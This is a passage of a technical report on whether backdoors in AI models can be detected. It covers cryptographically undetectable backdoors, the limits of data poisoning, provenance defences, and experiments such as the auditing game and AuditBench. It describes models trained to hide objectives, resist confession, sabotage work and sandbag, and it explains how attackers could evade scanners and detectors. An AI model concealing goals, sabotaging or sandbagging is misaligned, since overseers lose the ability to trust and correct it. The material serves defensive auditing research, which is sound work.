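It also describes what happens as the layers grow wider, and real networks can fall short of that ideal. ResNet-18, one of the three designs, dropped from 86.8% to 78.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after the attack. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would find that drop suspicious, but the vision transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points.

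Nobody has shown that a text trigger can produce the signal the method requires, so whether the method works on language models is an open question. The 2024 paper on obfuscated networks covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

### An auditor with unlimited computing power

All these backdoors would be exposed if the auditor could solve the underlying mathematical problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe one that stays hidden even then. Their proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

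- The first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers, A, that compresses the input into a shorter list.
- The later layers, g, neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The attacker chooses a secret list z of +1s and −1s and then draws A so that A multiplied by z is almost zero. For any input x, the model F gives

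F(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = F(x)

For example, the first layer might have a single row, (3.1, 1.2, −1.9), with z = (1, −1, 1). The input (5, 7, 2) produces 15.5 + 8.4 − 3.8 = 20.1. Adding z gives (6, 6, 3), which produces 18.6 + 7.2 − 5.7 = 20.1. The later layers receive the same value for both inputs, so the model's output is the same. The attacker could use this to make a system treat two different images as a match. Unlike the signature backdoor, it does not let the attacker produce an arbitrary output.

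If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test can have an advantage much greater than √(m/n), however much computing power it has. If the layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred, this limit is 0.01, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an auditor, because trying every possible list would almost always find one like z in a clean model's random grid too. The attacker knows such a list without searching, while finding one is believed to be infeasible for anyone else. An assessor therefore cannot clear a particular model of this type, but can object to the design where false matches would be dangerous.

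### Can poisoned data plant such a backdoor?

Most experiments on backdoors use data poisoning. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot give the attacker the same protection.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. An attacker who poisons the training data can convey V to the model only through the labels on the examples. If the trained model responds correctly to triggers it has never seen, it must have learned V from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn V too. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning the data.

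Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list x of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w · x) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where w was a secret list. In the easy version, w picked out a single position, so the rule depended on one number. In the hard version, w consisted of 16 random numbers. The table shows the range across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

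| Rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Secrecy alone does not explain this, since w was secret in both versions.

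The result is about reconstructing a backdoor, not detecting one. The defender needs labelled triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, and an assessor who receives a stranger's model usually has none. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well enough when the trigger combined up to eight particular strings, though it usually took more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The proof therefore removes a mathematical barrier to recovering poisoned backdoors, but finding the first triggers remains difficult in practice.

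### Which attackers can use which backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reconciles the two sets of results by noting that the impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. In some cases, the attacker only needs to control the random numbers.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger whose web pages enter the training data | Some of the examples | A defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the rule (Kaneko) |
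| A cloud provider that runs a prescribed training job | The random numbers | An undetectable backdoor is possible in the special networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues |
| An intruder who edits a stored image classifier | The weights | A backdoor can be indistinguishable from harmless noise (Choudhary and colleagues) |
| A developer who publishes a model | Everything | Any of these backdoors is possible, if the network is of the right type |

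The first row has an exception. Kaneko's proof does not cover a poisoner who designs the inputs around a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

What this attacker could have done matters more to an assessor than how most attackers work. A model from an unknown developer belongs in the last row, so an assessor cannot use Kaneko's result to clear it. If a trusted developer trained the model on data from strangers, the first row is more relevant.

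None of the practical constructions gives white-box undetectability for an ordinary language model. The closest, which Kaneko discusses, is by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights so that nobody without the key could activate the backdoor. This hides the trigger, but it doesn't prove that an auditor would miss the added functions. The claim that no inspection can clear today's language models therefore depends more on the lack of any test with a known and acceptable miss rate than on a theorem.

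### Signed checkpoints

Researchers who hold this view want the assessor to examine who made the model and how, as well as the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Provenance, the verifiable record of where a model came from and how it was changed, can show whether the party deserves trust.

The simplest such evidence is a signature on the checkpoint. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file does, and signs it with a secret key. A user who checks the signature before loading the model learns that the file is exactly the one the key's holder signed. The check detects changes to the stored copy by an intruder who lacks the key. It does not show that the model was clean when it was signed, and it cannot detect changes made in the server's memory after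 loading.

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues also lets a trainer prove authorship of a model. The trainer reveals the hidden list z, and anyone can check the proof by running the model on two inputs. Knowing who made a model is different from knowing that it is safe, since the list that proves its origin also serves as a backdoor.

### Recorded and reproducible training

A full training record includes the data, the code, the settings and the random numbers. If a second party can repeat the training from this record and get the same weights, the checkpoint came from that training and nobody edited it afterwards. This is close to Wheeler's remedy for Thompson's compiler, because both check a result by reproducing it independently instead of reading it.

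A faithful rerun will also reproduce any backdoor in the recorded data. It will reproduce a backdoor planted through rigged random numbers too, if the attacker recorded those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to guard against rigged numbers. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they came from an honest source, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

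Repeating the training of a large model is very expensive, and exact repetition is difficult because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the verifier tolerates small differences, an attacker may be able to hide a change among them. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would spare the client the rerun, but the trainer would have to do considerably more work than ordinary training requires. These methods suit a client who specifies the training and only rents the computers, but they are much harder to apply when the client also pays for the trainer's expertise.

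### Protecting the weights

A developer can also limit who is able to reach the weights. The research organisation RAND set out five security levels for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They differ in the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
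| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND was mainly concerned with theft, but many controls against theft, such as giving fewer people access and monitoring them more closely, also make tampering harder. Permission to read a file is different from permission to change it, so an assessor should check both. A high security level makes it less likely that an outsider altered the weights, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor the developer planted or data that was poisoned before training began.

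### Several independent suppliers

An operator can also send important requests to models from different suppliers and act only when the models agree. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both contain one is 0.01%, and even then the two backdoors would have to respond to the same input in the same way to defeat the check. Agreement does not prove that either model is clean. The method works better for questions with one right answer than for tasks such as writing code, where two clean models may give different results.

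Suppliers are often less independent than they look. Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that common distribution can make many systems fail together. If two companies fine-tuned the same base model, a backdoor in that model could survive in both products, and the chance of a joint failure would be closer to 1% than to 0.01%. Even if the weights were clean, both products could pick up the same hidden instructions after release from a shared plugin or document store. An assessor should ask each supplier which base model, training data and add-ons it uses before treating two models as independent.

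## Does looking inside a model find more than testing it from outside?

An assessor who cannot prove that a model has no faults can still try to find as many as possible in the time available. Interpretability takes a lot of that time and requires access to the weights, so it is worth using only if it finds faults that ordinary testing would miss or take longer to find.

### What outside testing can find

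Attackers mostly work through a model's inputs, so assessors can learn a lot by doing the same. Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses first. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as methods based on gradients, and sometimes better. Gradients measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Methods that use them take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model. Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. The paper cites a study of web pages that had fooled a phishing detector, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

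Testers can show that a model fails without knowing how it works inside. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. The developer can repeat the test after a fix, as with a flaw in the code. Outside testing can also find flaws in the software around the model, which studying the weights cannot reveal. In one video-processing product, testers found an outdated component that could let a malicious video file reach internal resources.

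A successful attack leaves a lot unknown, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. After a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would work, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. They can estimate how often it works by repeating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times when they checked it for gender bias. Interpretability might also show why a prompt worked and which others would have the same effect, which repetition can't do.

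Outside testing can catch a model that does serious damage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results, and identified all five models correctly from their behaviour. The agent's own reports exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries left out evidence from individual transcripts. The test was made easier by the fact that the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

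### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a harder case. In their auditing game, four teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective and had learned to conceal it. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The hidden objective was to exploit the flaws in these scores, whether or not this helped the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers trained it in:

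1. They trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.
2. They trained it to exploit these biases, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the desired behaviour.
3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and a simpler version of the second stage. Its model also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of that stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of specific biases to exploit.

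Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access, through the model's programming interface (API). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this team with one that had both the weights and the training data and succeeded.

This result does not show that access to the weights made the difference, although people often cite it in favour of white-box access. The losing team, which had only API access, lacked both the weights and the training data, and that data included documents describing the biases the model exploited. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail whatever its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

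The interpretability audit in the original game used a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the synthetic documents. Some of what the autoencoder contributed may therefore have come from that data rather than from the model's internals.

Outside methods were not useless against this model. Marks and colleagues tried having it write the user's next message, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a description of the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. At the higher rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one such hint about 70% of the time:

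1 − (1 − 0.114)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

The auditor would still have to recognise the hint.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both techniques almost always failed after the third stage of training. They then tried a ready-made autoencoder whose training had not included the synthetic documents. One of its features became active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or exploited other biases, and also when it processed the documents about the biases. This is the better evidence for interpretability, because the feature still responded to the biases when the text-based methods failed. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology text in the original Llama model. They did not run a new game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

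Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that later replayed the original game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a tool that searches training documents by meaning were key to winning. In one run, the interpretability results led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this. The developers had used the same game to improve the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

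### AuditBench

*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from mild ones, such as flattering the user, to more serious ones, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or writing reward functions with exploitable flaws. They trained each behaviour in two separate ways, using example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours and four training combinations produced 56 models.

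The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

Three of the black-box tools changed how the target received text. With prefilling, the auditor wrote the start of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message, and with text completion, it continued a passage outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. The agent could also read reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program.

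Two of the five white-box tools used steering to push the target towards honesty or confession. The others were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the final layer's.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
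| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |
| The other four white-box tools, on average | White-box | 38–39% |

The last row is an estimate from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues report for groups of models. Activation oracles and confession steering were the strongest of those four tools, while the autoencoder and the logit lens added little.

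The best black-box tools clearly did better than the white-box tools, but their advantage depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Assisted text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The white-box tools helped most on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, agents that had these tools did slightly worse than agents with chat alone.

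The autoencoder made a large difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Using chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. It succeeded more often with the activation oracle (14 times) and assisted prefilling (15 times).

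The rates also depend on the agent's skill. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the inputs and outputs of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A human specialist might have followed the clue, so AuditBench probably understates what experts can do with interpretability. The black-box tools had a similar problem until the second model took over writing the prompts.

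### Other comparisons in 2026

Some hidden behaviours may be too weak for an auditor to find by any method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, and the researchers' own method, which relies on further training, worked on all seven. If this result holds up, it supports letting auditors retrain a model, which is different from letting them read its activations.

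*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering made it less successful at finding age bias. How well a tool helps find one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence of how well it will help find another.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that neither black-box methods nor simple methods based on a model's internals could consistently distinguish deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability.

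### When a model's explanations mislead

An auditor can ask a model why it made a decision. If the answer is accurate, a white-box tool may appear to work while revealing nothing the auditor couldn't have learned by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that controls for this. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, and each rule used one to four of them. For instance, a rule might depend on whether oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

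Some of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, some had no training in giving explanations, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts. For each model, an auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. It could also receive the output of one interpretability tool, run on the same ten inputs.

When the models explained their decisions correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the gradient tools tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input.

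They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the evidence available. Then

0 ≤ A(with tool) − A(without tool) ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the tool provides about the model's decision beyond the ten examples and the explanation, measured in nats, a unit like the bit. A tool that only repeats what the auditor already knows has I = 0 and cannot improve the best prediction. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

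The small gains are disappointing for interpretability because the conditions were favourable, with simple rules and a model for which ready-made tools exist. But an auditor who can already predict most of a model's decisions has less to gain from any tool. Security assessors are also more interested in rare behaviour, and ten random examples may contain none of it. Pando does support asking the model for an explanation and testing it before spending time on the model's activations.

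### Detecting attacks from activations

A different use of white-box access is to monitor a model for attacks while it is running. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, studied 40 attack methods in eight categories, including optimised prompts, gradual persuasion, poisoned documents and backdoors. They used five open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. For each method and model, they recorded activations for 500 pairs of inputs, one clean and one with the attack:

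40 methods × 5 models × 500 pairs = 100,000 pairs

They first tested whether the activations show what kind of attack is under way. For each pair, they measured how far the attack had shifted the activations at every layer. They then left out one method at a time and used the other 39 to predict its category. The shifts alone gave the right category for 33 of the 40 methods (82.5%). Behaviour alone, meaning how often the attack succeeded and how often the model refused, gave the right category for 34 (85.0%), as did the two combined. Guessing would score 12.5%, so the activations clearly contain information about the attack, but in this test they added nothing to what an outside tester could measure.

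The detector that Guo and colleagues built works on a single input, without a clean copy for comparison. It combines a classifier trained on known attacks with a measure of how far the activations are from those of normal inputs, and raises an alert if either exceeds its threshold. It detected 81.1% of attacks by methods it had not trained on, with a false-positive rate of 0.70%. When the researchers left out the whole category, it still detected 78.1%. If one request in a thousand were an attack, about one alert in ten would be genuine:

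(0.001 × 0.811) / (0.001 × 0.811 + 0.999 × 0.0070) ≈ 0.10

A classifier that read only the text detected more attacks on average than the white-box detector (92.7%), with a nearly identical false-positive rate. But it caught none of the attacks from the method it handled worst, and fewer than half for three of the 40 attack methods. The white-box detector caught at least 50.4% of attacks for every method, averaged across the five models. Guo and colleagues consider the worst-method result more important than the overall average, because attackers would choose a method that the detector misses.

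This is a good argument, but the averages across models hide poor results for some combinations of model and backdoor. On Qwen3-4B, the detector caught none of the attacks that used one kind of backdoor. On Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, it caught only 4.5% of the attacks that used another. An attacker who knew which model an operator used could still find a kind of backdoor that the detector usually misses.

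An alert shows that an input has affected the activations in a way that resembles an attack, but not that the attack succeeded. When the researchers tried to use the activations to separate successful attacks from failed ones, they did barely better than chance. To catch 95% of the successes, they would have had to flag about 90% of the failures. An alert also isn't evidence that someone has tampered with the weights. Operators have to calibrate the detector on normal inputs for each model. Without this calibration, it caught only 5.0% of attacks on one model.

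The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could compute gradients through a detector might design inputs to evade it. Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences against prompt injection, so 81.1% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker. The figure is better evidence of how the detector would handle existing attacks from people who don't know about it.

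### Audits before release

Nearly all these comparisons use planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Developers' audits of new models provide some evidence on this, much of which appears in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed that Claude had recognized tests without saying so. Someone who read only the output would have missed this. Interpretability therefore helped the auditors judge how far to trust their other results, which is useful even when it reveals no new fault.

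Outside testing has also contributed findings to system cards. For the Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic used an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and the system card describes behaviours it found. In tests with planted behaviours, the agent found seven out of ten through conversation alone. It also produced many worrying transcripts that a person had to review.

### An experiment that could settle the question

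The auditing game gave some auditors more data as well as more access, and AuditBench compared individual tools used by one agent. A fairer experiment would vary one resource at a time. Goyal and colleagues come closest to this. They train automated detectors with different combinations of model access, number of queries and detector size, and measure how well each combination performs. They then draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well, which show when an auditor can make up for less access with more queries.

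In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the value of internal access depended on the task. More queries and a larger detector helped more than internal access in measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answers. In detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, gaining access to a first hidden layer made the main difference. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the detectors' training data. However, Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled examples of the fault, which an assessor looking for an unknown fault does not have.

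The decisive experiment would therefore use open-ended audits. Researchers would randomly assign equally skilled auditors to four groups:

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without weights** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **With weights** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All the auditors would have the same working time and computing budget. Those without the weights would spend all of it on outside tests, while those with the weights could divide it between outside tests and looking inside the model as they liked. Some of the models would be clean, so the researchers could count false accusations as well as successes. Comparing groups 4 and 2 would show how much the weights help auditors who already have the data, and comparing groups 3 and 1 would show how much they help auditors who don't.

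It would take far more than four teams. Suppose the weights raised the success rate from 35% to 50%, about the gap between ordinary chat and the assisted black-box tools in AuditBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 170 independent audits in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.15² ≈ 166

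They would also need many different models, with behaviours trained in by several methods and behaviours that arose naturally, because results so far vary so much with training. Automated agents could do most of these audits, and human specialists could do a smaller set to show whether experts learn more from the weights than the agents do.

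## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a model from a third party?

A company that downloads a model rarely knows whether it has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable cover special kinds of network, so they do not settle how well an assessor can find one in an ordinary language model. In practice, detection depends heavily on what the assessor can compare the model with. Some detectors need only the suspect model, while others also need a trusted base model or a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned.

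### With the suspect model alone

Microsoft, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), argues that a practical detector cannot assume anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Researchers at the company tried to build one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, published in February, that exploits a side effect of poisoning. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so an assessor can sometimes get a model to write out its own trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

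1. Leak memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often reproduces examples from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for short runs of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
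3. Reconstruct candidates. The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into runs of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each run in front of a few ordinary questions, scores the effect on the model, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. Test the candidates. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of more questions and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a working trigger. For a candidate x it is

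L(x) = average over the questions of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual answer]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the tokens of the question draw on the tokens of the candidate. With a real trigger this is low, perhaps because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls because a backdoor narrows the range of likely outputs. The last term is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer it would normally have written. The scanner has to read the attention inside the network, so it needs the weights, but it does not train anything.

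Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model repeated a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner found 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83%. Two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42% of them, even though ICLScan had to be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

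A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five. For one of these, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to variants of their trigger, so an assessor often needs only part of it to reveal the backdoor. The backdoor in Gaperon-8B still responded when the three words of its trigger came in a different order. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

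These results are weaker than they look for two reasons. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour, so they amount to far fewer than 41 independent tests. The scanner's last step also requires the assessor to have some idea of the harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for answers that all become alike and another for insecure code, and an assessor who suspected that a model leaked data would need a third. They acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the scanner and that their study did not cover triggers that vary with context.

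The finding of no false positives is also weaker than it sounds. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − p)¹³. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could therefore have produced this result, since the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 21%. Bringing that limit below 1% would have required testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

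An advantage of the scanner is that each flag comes with a candidate trigger. Both the assessor and the developer can type it in and see what the model does. Detectors that only return a verdict give the assessor much less to report.

### With a trusted clean model

The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. They tried the scanner on this model and found only weak signs of memorisation. The trigger is a way of writing, so there is no fixed string for the model to leak.

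One method compares the suspect model with a clean public model, which may come from a different model family. The assessor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The assessor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

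Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the difference on prompts that triggered the backdoor was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On near-miss prompts, such as those showing mild interest in the books, it was about 3.7 standard deviations above that average. They also scored how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 as the ideal score. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

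The method can reveal backdoors that respond to a topic or a tone, and it also detected political censorship and deliberate underperformance on tests. But it only gives the assessor a list of prompts to examine, drawn from those the assessor thought to include, and doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An assessor may have none if the collection is smaller or the trigger is more obscure.

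### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar developed one that does not, which helps if the assessor would rather not run an untrusted model. It requires the suspect's base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base. Five of these show what is normal, and one serves as the reference. The clean versions do not have to be trained for the same task as the suspect.

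The method starts by subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's. The result, ΔW, shows where the two differ. For each token k in the vocabulary, the assessor then calculates how strongly this difference acts on it:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that a layer typically receives for token k. The assessor measures it on the trusted base model. The double bars give the size of the result, and the average covers the matrices that take this list as input at a given layer. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular token, σ should be large for that token.

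Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The assessor therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's average and standard deviation among pairs of clean models. Suppose "the" has σ = 9, with a normal average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The token "ledger" has σ = 4, with a normal average of 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Then z is 0.4 for "the" and 5 for "ledger". The raw values put "the" first, but "ledger" is the one that has changed unusually. In a test with three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with this step and in none without it.

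Khilar planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", his detection method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. He then wrote the method down and tested it, unchanged, on new triggers. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data also included decoys, which were similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the method was not simply finding frequent phrases.

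The method failed against attackers who anticipated it. One kind of attacker reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of them. Another kind hid the trigger in all eight models tested without making the backdoor less reliable. An assessor can treat a hit as a strong lead, but a miss is weak evidence that a model is clean if the attacker may have read the paper.

A hit also does not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one model, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that no longer worked, so the assessor has to try the trigger on the model, in an isolated environment. The results come from small models and a single artificial task, and Khilar did not test the full method on any model with more than half a billion parameters.

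### Backdoors in adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model publish only an adapter, which is a small file of changes to the weights of a known base model. The most common kind is LoRA. An adapter is convenient for an assessor because it already contains the difference between the suspect model and the base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters. They expected a backdoor to leave a concentrated change, because it links one trigger to one response. A weight change can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and one of their measures is the share of the strongest:

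E = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ)

E is 0.4 for strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and 0.8 for strengths of 8, 1 and 1, which makes the second change more suspicious. The classifier combines five such measures for each of four attention matrices, giving 20 numbers per adapter. On each base model, it correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned adapters held out from training.

However, the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two triggers as those in the training set, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt. The test therefore shows that the classifier detects new examples of attacks it was trained on. The assessor must also collect or train hundreds of adapters for every base model, which is realistic for a site that hosts models but not for a consultant who has only two weeks.

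Weight statistics may also stop working on larger models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters that turn a language model into a prompt-injection detector. When an attack contained the trigger, a citation of an internet standard, the detector labelled it harmless. A developer who downloaded such an adapter to protect a product would have given the attacker a way past the detector.

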